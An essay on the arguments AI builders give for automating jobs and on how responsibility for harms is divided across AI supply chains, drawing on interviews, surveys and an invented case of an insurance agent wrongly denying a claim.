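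A paper about how a robot grips a box may reasonably give the phrase only one sentence. Nakajima and colleagues also looked only at the sentences containing the key words and the three sentences on either side, so they would have missed a job mentioned elsewhere in a paper. Still, researchers use the phrase to explain why anyone would want the robot. One of the few definitions, "social roles that users may not be interested in taking on themselves", depends on what the robot's users want, and they may not be the people doing the job now.

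Danger is the easiest of the three to check because governments collect injury statistics, but these are incomplete. Nakajima and colleagues cite estimates that administrative records miss up to 70% of workplace injuries, partly because workers are afraid to report them. Safety researchers have also focused on industries that employ mostly men, although care and service workers run a higher risk of muscle and joint injuries from repetitive tasks and long hours of standing. A proper survey of dangerous work might well reveal more tasks for builders to automate.

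Outsiders are worse at judging what is dull or dirty. Social scientists have repeatedly found that gravediggers, sanitation workers and others in stigmatised jobs see themselves positively, according to Riek and Irani. They also describe a Japanese nursing home that tried Hug, a robot that lifted patients and could have spared care workers serious back injuries. Within days the staff had put it in a closet. Residents found it uncomfortable, and the workers still wanted to do the lifting despite the danger, because they felt that the robot took away the most important part of the job, which was caring for people with their own hands.

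The same difficulty arises with office software. The title of Martin Berg's chapter on robotic process automation, "Hate it? Automate it!", suggests automating the work people hate, but someone has to decide which tasks that includes. A clerk may hate typing in payments but like talking to suppliers, and an agent that handles invoices on its own takes over both. According to Nakajima and colleagues' summary, Berg argues that people's ideas about what to automate depend on their values about human activity and work. The survey by Shao and colleagues found that workers do want to hand over a good deal of their work, so the argument for automating what people hate can be a good one when the workers chose the task and keep their jobs afterwards.

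The argument that automation spares people dull work is much weaker when the whole job disappears. A clerk who hates the job but stays presumably has no better option, and losing the job doesn't create one. Riek and Irani add that many people in supposedly dull or dirty jobs badly need the wages, and that low pay and bad conditions are often what make these jobs unpleasant.

According to the labour-shortage argument, a machine displaces no one if it does a job so unpleasant that nobody will take it. In *notes on AI, labor, and China*, the journalist Jasmine Sun describes a visit to the Chinese company Galbot, where staff said their pharmacy robot could work night shifts that people won't. Riek and Irani reply that shortages usually have causes such as low pay, burnout or the cost of housing, which technology doesn't fix. An employer who automates the vacancies has less reason to raise wages,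 so existing staff may miss out on a pay rise.

An employer can respond to a labour shortage by raising pay, but this mostly attracts people from other employers, who then have vacancies of their own. Higher pay therefore helps little in a country whose whole workforce is shrinking, and some of the Chinese teams Sun met proposed fully automated factories because of this decline. This makes the shortage argument more convincing for an ageing economy than for one employer that pays badly. The machine also has to be able to do the job. Riek and Irani describe companies that tried to make up for a shortage of mental-health workers with chatbots, some of which encouraged people with eating disorders to starve themselves.

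### The agent frees people for better work

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and others say that AI companies should build tools that augment workers. Augmentation protects a clerk's job only if the agent leaves some of the work to a person and the employer keeps paying that person. A builder can require human approval for every payment, but the employer decides how many clerks to employ.

The same software can therefore augment one person and replace another. In Sun's example, an image generator at a design firm helps a senior designer try out more ideas for a brand, but it also lets editors make their own blog illustrations, which used to be the junior designer's job. A growing start-up with a long list of features to build may give its engineers a coding agent and keep hiring, while a declining software firm may buy the same agent and dismiss half its engineers.

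AI tools introduced to help people with their work can end up automating it. Riek and Irani cite a study by Raisch and Krakowski of two companies that began by giving staff AI tools to work with: the bank JP Morgan Chase, in human resources, and the fragrance maker Symrise. After about a year, the staff had unwittingly trained the tools to do key parts of their jobs.

Optimists reply that when work gets cheaper, customers want more of it. Sun reports that the venture capital firm a16z makes this case with financial analysts and radiologists, who remained in demand as technology made their work more productive. Whether it holds for a given job depends on how strongly customers respond to the lower price. Let $A$ be the output per worker. Suppose that labour is the only cost and that competition passes all savings on to customers, so the price is proportional to $1/A$. If $\varepsilon$ is the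 elasticity of demand (roughly, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%), then sales are proportional to $A^{\varepsilon}$, and the number of workers needed is

$$L \propto \frac{A^{\varepsilon}}{A} = A^{\varepsilon-1}.$$

Employment grows if the elasticity of demand is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. When agents let each person do 50% more, an elasticity of 1.5 means 22% more jobs, and an elasticity of 0.5 means 18% fewer. Demand for software may be very elastic, since most organisations have a long list of programs they want. The elasticity for invoices is probably close to zero, because companies don't buy more supplies when invoices become cheaper to process. In that case, the same 50% gain would eliminate about a third of the clerks' jobs.

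Sun objects that the optimists assume every extra piece of work still needs a person. The formula depends on the same assumption, so it fails if the agent can do the additional work alone. Sales could then rise without employment rising.

In the spring of 2026 the evidence was mixed. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) reports that openings for software engineers on the job site Indeed were up more than 18% from a year earlier, while openings overall were down 4.3%. Stanford researchers had found that unemployment was rising mainly in the sectors least exposed to AI. But *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (Sun, 2026), a New York Times essay, reports that employment was falling for young workers in exposed occupations, including software engineering and customer service. Both can be true if companies want more senior engineers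 and fewer junior ones. Job openings also don't measure how many people are hired, and agents have improved a lot since then.

Some employers chose to cut jobs. Jack Dorsey's company Block laid off nearly half of its employees in March 2026, and Dorsey said coding agents had made it possible to restructure any company. Block's shares rose 25% in after-hours trading. The economist Zoë Hitzig, formerly of OpenAI, told Sun that executives feel they have to cut jobs when others say they are cutting because of AI, which may bring layoffs sooner than efficiency gains alone would.

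In an essay quoted by Fortune (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urges AI companies to steer customers towards "innovation", where the same people do more, rather than "cost savings", where fewer people do the same thing. He concedes that the market will eventually produce both. Even if a vendor designs a product around new work and doesn't advertise headcount reductions, customers can still use it to cut staff.

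The promise of *better* work is harder to test, because people disagree about what makes a job good. Riek and Irani point to attendants who run between self-checkout machines fixing errors, and to workers at an automated recycling plant who constantly repair and correct the system. In a McKinsey survey they cite, most of the more than 300 executives called retraining very important, but very few had invested in it. They also cite the legal scholar Cynthia Estlund's more controversial claim that automation has removed more work than it has created over the past 30 years. Even if that is right, it leaves out the benefit to people who buy the goods that automation makes cheaper.

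Riek and Irani also complain both that automation displaces workers and that many machines are so unreliable that looking after them takes more work than doing the job by hand. These complaints are hard to reconcile, because a machine that unreliable can't displace many people for long, although an employer may dismiss staff before finding this out. For work on a computer, the complaint about unreliability is much weaker now that agents score so much higher on the Remote Labor Index.

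A useful comparison of machine shops comes from the journalist Simon Head. At a workshop in Chemnitz, Germany, trained machinists with a strong union received specifications and decided for themselves how to use advanced machine tools. At Caterpillar and John Deere in the United States, engineers dictated each step and the machinists carried it out. The equipment was automated in both countries, so the quality of the jobs depended heavily on who controlled the equipment. A builder who promises that automation will improve people's work is therefore predicting how the customer's managers will use it.

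### Somebody else would build it

The start-up Mechanize aims to automate the entire economy, and its founders do not promise that people will keep their jobs. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) call the choice between agents that replace people and tools that assist them a "false choice". They argue that agents will replace people whatever anyone decides, so a builder can only hasten this or wait for others to do it.

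They first argue that inventions appear once the conditions are right, whoever is around to make them. They cite Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, who independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and the Aztecs and the Spanish, who developed similar farming, cities and bureaucracies without any contact. They then argue that societies can give up a technology only if it has a good substitute. Countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but nuclear weapons had no substitute, and several countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. Finally, they argue that full automation has no good substitute, because even a better vacuum cleaner needs a person in the room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms unattended.

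Simultaneous invention is good evidence that a technology will appear, but much weaker evidence about when or in what form. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sun gives the example of the early internet, whose designers chose open protocols so that different networks could communicate. People still use those protocols. Nuclear weapons are also a weaker example than Barnett and colleagues suggest, since most countries still don't have any. Barnett and colleagues accept that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use.

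The timing of automation matters to the people who lose their jobs, even if they would have lost them eventually. Suppose that 10,000 clerks will lose their jobs to agents sooner or later, and that one company's work brings this forward by six months. Together, the clerks lose 5,000 years of employment because of that company, and some of them lose jobs they would otherwise have kept until they retired.

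The argument that automation is inevitable also reduces the credit a builder can claim. If agents will help to cure diseases no matter who builds them, Mechanize can take credit only for the cures arriving earlier. Barnett and colleagues think this speed-up is worth having, and it may be, but then they also have to count the jobs that end earlier as a result of their work.

Other writers have criticized different parts of the essay. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejects total determinism and argues that people can steer which technologies arrive first. Drago co-founded an AI company, Workshop Labs, so this is a disagreement among builders. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, largely accepts that technology shapes society but objects that Barnett and colleagues give almost no argument that the automated world will be good. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that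 disputes about the future of AI are best understood as philosophical disagreements about the history of technological change, which would mean that better benchmarks won't settle them.

A milder argument, common at the large AI companies, is that a less careful rival would take their place if they stopped. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls humanity's entry into the age of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". Researchers told Sun that if Anthropic left the race, OpenAI, Google and xAI would carry on, and that by staying they could at least make the product safer. This argument can hold even if the whole future isn't fixed, but only if the rival would do the same work about as fast, the careful company behaves differently, and its presence doesn't make everyone else go faster.

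The argument works better for some harms than for others. A careful company might build an agent that refuses to help with weapons or to pay forged invoices. But an agent that never pays a forged invoice is easier to leave unattended and so is a better replacement for the clerk, which means care about safety could increase job losses. To defend its part in those losses, a company would have to show that it also acts differently from other companies on jobs, for instance by publishing unwelcome findings or supporting help for displaced workers. In Sun's account, Anthropic was more willing than OpenAI to publish bad news about AI, but by spring 2026 it had not endorsed any specific economic legislation.

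Replaceability is also doubtful for the most senior researchers. Sun points out that companies offer them pay packages of $100 million because few people have the necessary skills. An ordinary engineer has a stronger claim to be replaceable, though whoever takes the job could have been doing other work.

Even where the argument is sound, it excuses a company for continuing only if its rivals wouldn't stop too. It also gives every company a reason to want an agreement that binds its rivals, which may help explain why several company leaders called in 2026 for the industry to slow down. Believing in the race can also make it worse. Sun writes that if every company thinks human-replacing AI is inevitable, each has a reason to try to build it first.

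### The gains will pay for the losses

Two weeks after their essay on inevitability, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argued more fully in *Life after work* that automation is desirable. They accept that full automation could push wages below what people need to survive, but they expect most people to be much richer because people also receive income from property, investments and governments. They say an AI workforce could grow into the trillions, and they call a tenfold rise in economic output a conservative estimate. They calculate that if US tax revenue rose in proportion, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

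Economists distinguish between a change whose winners could compensate the losers and one whose winners actually do. If output rose tenfold, there would be enough money to compensate the losers. Barnett and colleagues give two main reasons to think that governments would share it. Rich countries have raised public social spending from less than 10 percent of national income in the early 20th century to between 15 and 35 percent now. They have also done this against the interests of the wealthy, who would have abolished progressive taxes long ago if they controlled politics.

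But all this happened while governments and employers needed workers. Amodei has said that democracy depends on the leverage ordinary people have from creating economic value, and that things become "kind of scary" without it. Pensioners are a partial counterexample, since they receive large transfers without working. But most of them used to work, and current workers' taxes help fund those transfers. No democracy has supported nearly its whole population through transfers.

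Barnett and colleagues use Qatar to show what life could be like, with humanity in the position of Qatar's citizens and AI in the position of its migrant workers. Migrants make up about 94% of the workforce, and the small minority of citizens receive generous pensions and can retire at 50. The citizens get this income because the state gives it to them and excludes the migrants, so the example doesn't show that people without such a privileged position would receive anything.

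They also limit their reassurance to citizens of high-income democracies, and admit that elsewhere people with no capital might starve. This exception is large because a company in London can use an agent to replace invoice clerks in Manila. The British government could tax the savings, but it has no obvious reason to send the money to the Philippines.

It is more practical for a builder today to ask whether their company is helping to bring the compensation about. Altman wrote in 2021 that without heavy taxes on land and AI companies' shares, most people would end up worse off. In April 2026 an OpenAI white paper proposed higher taxes on capital gains, a 32-hour working week and a public fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI companies. When Sun asked which legislation it supported, OpenAI named none, but said it had discussed the fund with members of Congress and the Trump administration.

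OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has also helped fund a political group that spent over $2 million on advertisements against Alex Bores. Bores, a congressional candidate, had introduced safety rules for large AI developers and proposed taxing AI to pay Americans directly. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supported Bores. According to Fortune, Anthropic's employees have pledged billions of dollars' worth of their shares to charity, and the company is matching the donations. The donors choose where this money goes, and workers displaced by automation have no claim on it.

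Anyone who justifies present losses by pointing to future compensation needs some reason to expect it, even an engineer who reasonably thinks that redistribution is the government's job. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described to Sun a future in which someone who might have worked in customer service becomes a better-paid teaching assistant. When Sun asked whether Anthropic would lobby for the redistribution this requires, Clark called policy advocacy "the end of a very, very long chain of work".

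Money may not replace what people lose when their work is automated. The Democratic pollster David Shor has found that a universal basic income is unpopular with American voters but a guaranteed job has support. Sun told 80,000 Hours that many AI researchers look forward to endless leisure and don't realise how many other people want to work.

Builders often promise more leisure. *'Godfather of AI' says billionaires like Elon Musk are right* (Fore, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, expects AI to lead to a four-day week. Riek and Irani reply that people who save time with machines often spend it on more work. Washing machines and refrigerators did not reduce the time Americans spent on housework, because standards of cleanliness rose. Riek and Irani may be too pessimistic about the economy as a whole, since higher standards are also a benefit and richer workers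 can afford to work less. But workers will get a shorter week with the same pay only if an employer or a law grants it. The people with the best agents haven't used them to work less. Sun found Anthropic engineers working 80-hour weeks while musing about a future without work.

### Builders are automating their own jobs too

Software engineers joke about replacing themselves with coding agents, and Chinese AI researchers spoke eagerly to Sun about building their own replacements, which is how they defined artificial general intelligence. The implied argument is that builders ask others to accept only what they accept themselves. This answers the charge of hypocrisy well, and it suggests that they sincerely think the technology is worth having.

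But builders and the people whose work they automate face very different risks. A researcher at a leading AI company may earn a million dollars a year and own shares that rise in value as agents replace more people. Amodei has written that it may be possible to keep paying employees long after they stop providing economic value, and that Anthropic is considering options for its own staff. An invoice clerk whose employer buys an agent has no shares in the company that built it. The researcher also chose to take the risk, but can't consent to it for anyone else.

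Some people take jobs building agents at AI companies to protect themselves from automation. Sun told the political scientist Rory Truex that young people in Silicon Valley often explain taking a job by saying they have to escape the "permanent underclass", a half-joking name for everyone who hasn't built up wealth by the time AI makes their labour worthless.

Builders experience the effects of agents early because they use them at work. In one experiment that Anthropic published and Sun describes, junior engineers who relied on coding agents weren't much faster and understood their work less well afterwards. But builders' experience may mislead them about other occupations. Sun notes that most AI researchers have only ever worked in software, and that most other jobs are much harder to automate.

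### What researchers say in private

Sun's interviews are the best available account of how people at the leading AI companies reconcile all this with their work. For a personal project, Sun interviewed researchers off the record for about an hour each and asked how they expected AI to affect the world. Some were friends or acquaintances and others were strangers. The New York Times essay drew on more than 50 interviews, with economists and policy experts as well as technical researchers. This is journalism, and Sun did not try to find a representative sample, so the interviews can show which reasons researchers give but not what share of researchers hold them.

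Sun asked the builders what advice they would give to an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades. Almost all, whatever their politics, said they had no idea and that there might not be many jobs left. Sun then asked why they were building the technology. The most common answer was that success would bring cures for diseases, cheap goods and freedom from work. Many also said that somebody would build it regardless, that they could make it go better from inside, or that they wanted to secure their own financial future.

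Hardly any of these reasons concern workers who lose their jobs next year. Sun's list also omits two claims that are common in public: that the work is dull and that agents merely assist people. This may be partly because Sun asked about AI in general and not about a particular product. An engineer who builds an invoice agent might well say sincerely that the typing is tedious.

Sun writes that industry sources expressed more extreme worries about jobs off the record and "suddenly became optimists" when the microphone was on. An OpenAI employee said that Chris Lehane, the company's policy chief, would not release research on a problem until the company had a solution. Lehane told Sun that the aim was to inform policy, not to do "niche" academic research. Whichever account is right, the company's public statements did not reliably reflect what its employees feared.

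But public statements aren't always more reassuring. Mechanize announces that wages will collapse, and both of its essays end by inviting software engineers to apply for a job. Sun calls this kind of statement "vice signaling", where a start-up tries to look daring by promising something that others find alarming. It may attract recruits, just as Galbot's description of a robot that needs no sleep may attract customers. Builders choose their public arguments for a particular audience, which often doesn't include the people whose work they automate.

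Of the reasons researchers give, they would have least reason to invent the wish for a financial stake, because it makes them look selfish. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, gave Sun a similar explanation on the record. He said people take jobs they find distasteful because they think there will be few chances to make money in the future. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Sun for 80,000 Hours, wondered whether such talk was mostly irony and posturing. Sun agreed that few people literally believe in a permanent underclass, but had seen the idea affect where people chose to work. A friend of Sun's, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, said that about half of her cohort had decided to graduate early to take jobs at AI companies.

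## How building from parts divides responsibility

People who build AI tend to say they feel responsible for its effects. In *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*, Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) asked 51 software and AI practitioners how responsible they felt for the ethical implications of what they developed, and many answered near the top of a five-point scale. But when builders talk about particular systems, they often place the responsibility elsewhere. The developers whom Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed in 2019 left the main responsibility with users, regardless of how responsible they themselves felt.

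Respondents could give a high score on a scale without committing to anything. Rani and colleagues found the 51 respondents through personal contacts and online forums, and about half worked in ordinary software development, so the sample was not representative of builders. About 30% said they never worked with experts in fields such as ethics, sociology or law on AI projects, and only about 4% said they always did. Some people who felt responsible for the ethical side of their work probably had little help in judging it.

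In 2018, Stack Overflow, the programmers' question-and-answer site, asked developers who is ultimately most responsible for code that accomplishes something unethical. The survey, announced in *2018 developer survey results live* (2018), reached about 100,000 people in 183 countries, according to Computer Weekly. In the results reproduced in Verbeek-Mast's *The Reasonable Developer*, 57.5% chose upper management, 22.8% chose the person who came up with the idea, and 19.7% chose the developer who wrote the code. Yet 79.6% also said that developers have an obligation to consider the ethical implications of their code. According to freeCodeCamp, respondents held developers ultimately responsible for the safety of AI.

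These answers conflict less than they seem to. The obligation to consider the implications applies beforehand, while the question about unethical code concerns blame afterwards. That question also allowed only one answer, so a developer who thought that everyone involved shared the blame, but management slightly more than the rest, would have chosen management. The share of developers who accept some blame could therefore be much higher than 19.7%. But the wording of surveys can't explain why engineers who readily describe a possible harm then say that dealing with it is someone else's job. The way they divide up the work helps explain that.

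### The view from inside one part

Programmers have built large systems from separate parts, called modules, since the 1970s. Each module has an interface, a fixed description of what goes in and what comes out, and other programmers can ignore the rest. The programmer who wrote the invoice agent's mail connector can rewrite how it fetches messages without anyone else having to change their code. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, argue that engineers who work this way also learn to ignore the people on the other side of the interface.

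In one study, researchers interviewed 27 AI engineers, including employees of eight companies, academics and contributors to open-source projects. The companies ranged from small start-ups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers. Only one participant was a woman. The interviews took place before the current generation of agents, but the engineers already worked the way agent builders do now, by combining models, data and code that other people had made. They acknowledged possible harms fairly consistently, but mostly did not accept that addressing them was within their agency, capability or responsibility.

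General tools made far upstream have so many possible uses that no particular harm seems connected to them. One researcher, who had developed a procedure for improving machine-learning models, could think of nothing worrying about it beyond the general ways people can abuse machine learning. Another participant compared this kind of work to making a machine that makes pipe, which a customer then uses to make gun barrels. He didn't see how he could stop the harm, since he hadn't made the gun.

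One engineer, who had combined an open-source framework with existing models to demonstrate machine translation, began by apologising that his project was too simple to be of much use to research on ethics. He did not take full responsibility for the framework because other people had built it. He also didn't think it was his job to deal with biased translations, because his demonstrations were about speed and accuracy and any engineer who used them would know about bias. He thought final responsibility lay with the client who deployed a translation service. Widder and Nafus write that remarks like these came across as statements of fact, not excuses.

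The participants believed that control over a system's effects grows as the system gets closer to a specific use, but even the engineers nearest the users passed responsibility on. A technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence clients knew that his company vetted its customers, a form of control that a toolmaker lacks. He was also uneasy about depending on Facebook's headsets, because he didn't trust Facebook. But program managers stood between the engineers and the customers, and he was glad that this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". His company was changing its procedures so that he would have even less to do with customers.

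Responsibility was also divided inside companies. One engineer said nobody had given him time in the working week to think about responsible AI. A researcher who talked to customers said filling in the company's ethics assessment was not his role, although he suspected he would do it better than the engineers who did. At another firm, a team had a contractor write its first model card, a short document describing what a model is for and where it fails. Engineers wanted to work on features customers would see, and they didn't count the model card as one.

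Widder and Nafus studied only 27 people, some of them recruited through their own contacts, so they can't show how common these attitudes are. One of the two researchers worked on responsible AI at Intel, and so had an insider's knowledge and perhaps an insider's frustrations. Their main finding is still hard to dismiss, because people at every point in the chain gave such similar answers. If only the toolmakers had said that responsibility lay with people downstream, and those people had accepted it, this would have been an ordinary division of labour.

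### Knowledge without power, and power without knowledge

Other interviews suggest a second problem besides the number of parts. The people who understand a system have its purpose decided for them, often by people who don't understand it. Orr and Davis (2020) found this in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, for which they interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia, seven each from universities, the public sector and private companies. Lawmakers, employers and clients set the limits and goals, and the practitioners turned these into a working product. The practitioners saw users, and the software itself, as partly responsible for what happened after its release.

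Many practitioners put the law first. One in the public sector said that the question for an organisation was whether something was legal, and that whether it was ethical was "nice to think about". Company values mattered too, though practitioners did not always know them in detail. One in the private sector could not remember what their employer's motto stood for, but said it drove everything the company did and described the company as "a highly, highly ethical company".

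Clients had the most power over goals. One practitioner described data scientists who are told only to maximise profit or clicks, and whose software then places the company's advertisements on a neo-Nazi site because its visitors click on them so often. No one wanted that result, but the executives who chose the goal didn't understand the model well enough to foresee it, and the data scientists thought it wasn't their place to question the goal.

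Orr and Davis call the practitioners "constrained autonomous agents". Someone else tells them what to do, but they have to decide how, because nobody above them could. They accepted responsibility for these technical choices and worried about them. One practitioner admitted that they often made trade-offs naïvely, based on their own experience, without understanding what the trade-offs meant for other people. The practitioners took responsibility only for what matched their expertise, which did not include the system's purpose.

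*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) reports similar difficulties from 57 interviews with AI professionals, held in 2021 and 2023. A man who sold AI tools for customer service said that people were building "bits on bits on bits on bits", so nobody knew what had happened at the beginning or was fully accountable for the whole. Participants most often placed responsibility for biased results on the data. This is strange, since somebody collected the data and somebody else chose to use them. One developer made a similar point, telling his peers that they couldn't close their eyes and blame whatever had gone in. Another thought that no specific group was responsible, but added that only developers who knew the data could remove the bias.

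One participant had sat on an AI ethics committee at a large international organisation. He thought its members could have agreed on some basic standards. But they got stuck on whether an AI system could be a moral agent, and the committee broke up without adopting any standards.

Responsibility can be divided even within a single company. At IBM, 15 of the 35 developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed described limited ownership of risks, in some cases because the risk seemed to fall outside their job. The developer of the credit card agent said, "I'm the tech guy", and considered the organisation responsible if the agent's results weren't reproducible despite his best efforts. He said regulation was "not really my concern", although he had ranked invented answers as a serious risk partly because of regulation. He evidently cared about the harm and knew the rules mattered, but saw his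 own duty as making the software work as consistently as he could.

Some of the 35 would have done more, but the division of work limited what they could do, which is a better excuse than a narrow job description. One team's agent relied on a tool with a security weakness, and the team that owned the tool said fixing it was not a priority, so the first team had to look for a workaround. Another developer's product combined agents from different teams, so when an action failed it was hard to tell whose agent was at fault.

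### A wrongly denied insurance claim

An invented case helps show what each party could reasonably say. Suppose a home insurer uses an agent to decide small water damage claims under policies that cover burst pipes but not slow leaks. A customer's pipe bursts, and she submits photographs and a plumber's report, which gives the cause on its eleventh page.

The connector that fetches documents reads only the first ten pages. It returns them with a warning, but the framework (the code that passes messages between the model and its tools) writes the warning to a log that the model never receives. The model guesses from an old stain in one of the photographs that the cause was a slow leak, and the agent denies the claim. The consultant who installed the product had set it to deny claims under £2,000 without asking a person.

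| Party | What it knows | What it controls | What it would say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | Its models sometimes fill gaps with guesses | Training, and advice to customers | "We advise people to check important decisions." |
| Framework author | Warnings go to a log | Whether a warning stops the agent | "The warning was there for anyone who looked." |
| Connector author | The ten-page limit | The limit and the warning | "We documented the limit." |
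| Product team | Test results, all from short reports | Choice of parts, tests, default settings | "It passed our tests, and customers can require approval." |
| Consultant | The insurer wants 80% of small claims decided without staff | The approval setting | "The client asked for this and signed it off." |
| Insurer | Its policies, complaints and number of denials | Whether to use the agent, and who reviews denials | "We bought a tested product and hired experts to install it." |

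Everything in the last column is true, but each party describes something it did properly and leaves out what else it could easily have done. The framework author could have made the agent stop when a document arrived incomplete. The product team could have tested the agent on a long report. The insurer could have paid someone to read twenty denials a week. Any of these might have saved the claim, and none required knowing how the whole system worked.

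A long chain could make an agent safer, since it gives more people a chance to notice a flaw. Suppose each of the six parties independently has a 40% chance of catching one. The flaw gets past all of them only $0.6^6 \approx 5\%$ of the time. But if each party relaxes because it expects the others to check, and its chance falls to 10%, the flaw gets through $0.9^6 \approx 53\%$ of the time. One careful party with an 80% chance of catching it would miss it only 20% of the time. The translation engineer was relying on others in this way when he assumed that the next engineer would know about bias.

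Faults can be hard to find even in a system built from separate parts. In a well-designed modular system, an engineer can test each part separately and replace the bad one. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, argue that the chains of companies behind AI products lack this modularity. Many different inputs can lead a model to the same output, so an investigator can't work backwards from a denial to its cause. One system's output may also become another's training data. In the insurance case, the insurer might switch to a model that asks for the missing page and conclude that the old model was the problem, while the connector keeps cutting off reports. AI builders divide their responsibilities as if each fault lay within a single part, but the worst faults can arise from how the parts combine.

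Real chains are much longer than six. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, started with 36 model developers and used software to search public documents for the developers' links with other organisations. By October 2026 they had found about 9,700 organisations. This figure includes investors, regulators and competitors as well as suppliers, and a stricter filter for rarely appearing organisations removes more than half of them. But public documents omit private deals. An insurer that wanted to know who had contributed to its agent would have trouble finding out.

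### When not knowing is an excuse

Limited knowledge is a fair excuse in many of these cases, but what usually matters is whether builders could have foreseen the kind of failure that occurred. When they say they couldn't have known, they often mean that they couldn't have known about the particular victim. The connector's author has never heard of the customer with the burst pipe, but could still foresee that somebody would send a document longer than ten pages. Similarly, the model company knows that its models guess when information is missing, even though it can't predict this denial.

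The reason someone doesn't know also matters. A student whom Widder and Nafus interviewed was building software to detect cancer in X-ray images. He didn't know what the X-ray machine looked like or how much light came into it, so he couldn't judge the limits of his data. Better documentation wouldn't have helped much, because he lacked the background to interpret it. An hour with a radiographer might have helped, and the project's supervisors were better placed than he was to arrange it. A participant at another organisation has a stronger excuse than the virtual-reality engineer, who was pleased to know less. This participant couldn't say whether the US Army used the framework he worked on, and he wanted his employer to tell him where his software went and for what purpose.

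Widder and Nafus describe such ignorance as socially organised. Companies decide who meets customers, who sees the data and who gets time to ask questions, and these decisions determine what an engineer can know. The ignorance may be unintended. Keeping engineers out of meetings saves them time, and most managers who do it are probably thinking about the schedule. But a company that gains from its staff's ignorance can't use it as an excuse, because it could have arranged the work differently.

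One company in the study released the same machine-learning framework in two ways. Anyone could download the open-source version anonymously, while the other version required an email address. A participant preferred the second because it kept the company in touch with its users. So when open-source developers say that nobody can know who uses their software, this is at least partly because of how they chose to distribute it. Allowing anonymous downloads may still be a good choice, since requiring names would put off users with honest reasons for privacy, and an email address reveals little about what someone does with the software.

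A company that has grown too large to know each customer personally can still look for misuse. One participant knew all of his framework's clients and was confident that none of them did anything harmful, but he expected to lose track once there were 10,000. Banks have far more customers than that and still look for suspicious payments. A model company could similarly search its usage records for signs of misuse, though this creates a privacy problem.

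Seeing the people affected can change how an engineer understands a task. A client asked the one woman in the study to build software it called object tracking, and she watched the videos it had sent as training data. They showed garment workers working from six in the morning until nine at night, and she realised that the software would report them for taking a break. She may have been the only person on her team who looked at the videos. A colleague with the same skills and perhaps the same values who worked only on the model would have had no reason to object.

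### Keeping the parts and dividing the duties

One argument for building from parts is that nobody can build large systems any other way. An insurer can't train its own language model, and a model company can't learn the rules of every insurance policy. Cen and colleagues point out that organisations specialise because it is more efficient. Modularity can also make software better, though Widder and Nafus describe the evidence as mixed. Some studies found that modular programs needed fewer repairs and were easier to fix, while others found that having many small parts led to errors where the parts met.

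This reply is right about code. The framework author shouldn't have to understand insurance, and a rule that made everyone answerable for everything would probably lead people to sign forms without reading them. But people who write modular code can still share information about harm. They can hide the inner workings of a part to make it easy to use, while still disclosing its known failures and responding to a report from a customer three companies away.

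Widder and Nafus replace universal responsibility with "located accountability", which Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studied technology companies, argued for in 2002. She reasoned that nobody sees a whole system, so each person should answer for what they can see and do from their own position, and for their relations with the people who supply and use their work. She described developing a system as "entry into the networks of working relations" rather than making a separate device and handing it over. By this standard, the connector's author would have to keep in contact with some of the teams that use the connector, find out how it fails them, and treat their problems as part of the job, but would not have to imagine every possible misuse.

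Ethics checklists are usually written as if whoever fills one in can see the whole system. Several participants struggled with this. One, who was building a body scanner, felt he had no authority to answer the questions on his form about the broader business. Widder and Nafus consider three alternatives.

The most modest option is to divide the ethical work as carefully as the technical work. A manager would decide which questions belong to engineers and which to sales, design or legal staff, and each company in the chain would add what it knew to a shared model card. This fits how companies already operate, but it leaves out people outside the chain, such as the insurer's customers.

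A more demanding approach is to strengthen the links between companies. Buyers could ask where data came from and how much the people who labelled it earned, as buyers of physical goods already do, and contracts could require answers. Suppliers can also make harmful uses more difficult without preventing them. One team removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn a face detection tool into one for identifying people. A determined customer could still do it, but the team no longer treated control as all or nothing. The approach's weakness is that it relies on companies being candid. Start-up founders in another study felt they had to hide their ethics work from investors, who didn't want to see admissions of limitations.

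The most radical alternative is to give up modularity and build for particular people. The researcher Mary Gray's team met community health workers in North Carolina every week for 19 months, and then less often for another six, to make an intake form for patients. Software made with that much contact is far more likely to suit the people who use it. But this is an enormous effort for one form, and Widder and Nafus themselves ask what such a team would do about compilers and other basic tools it can't make itself. For the insurance agent, stronger links between companies look more realistic.

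Assigning duties by knowledge and control gives fairly definite results in the insurance case. The connector's author should return an error that other software can't easily ignore. The framework author should stop the agent when it receives one. The product team should test the combination, because it is the first to have all the parts together. The consultant should warn the insurer about unreviewed denials. The insurer should check a sample of them and give customers a quick way to reach a person.

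After the denial, the duties are divided differently. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish between stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating the victim and preventing a recurrence. The insurer is the obvious party to reverse the decision and pay the customer, since it has her contract and her money. But it can't repair the connector, which may be cutting off reports at fifty other insurers. If the insurer pays her without telling anyone about the fault, it has dealt properly with its own customer, but the fault remains.

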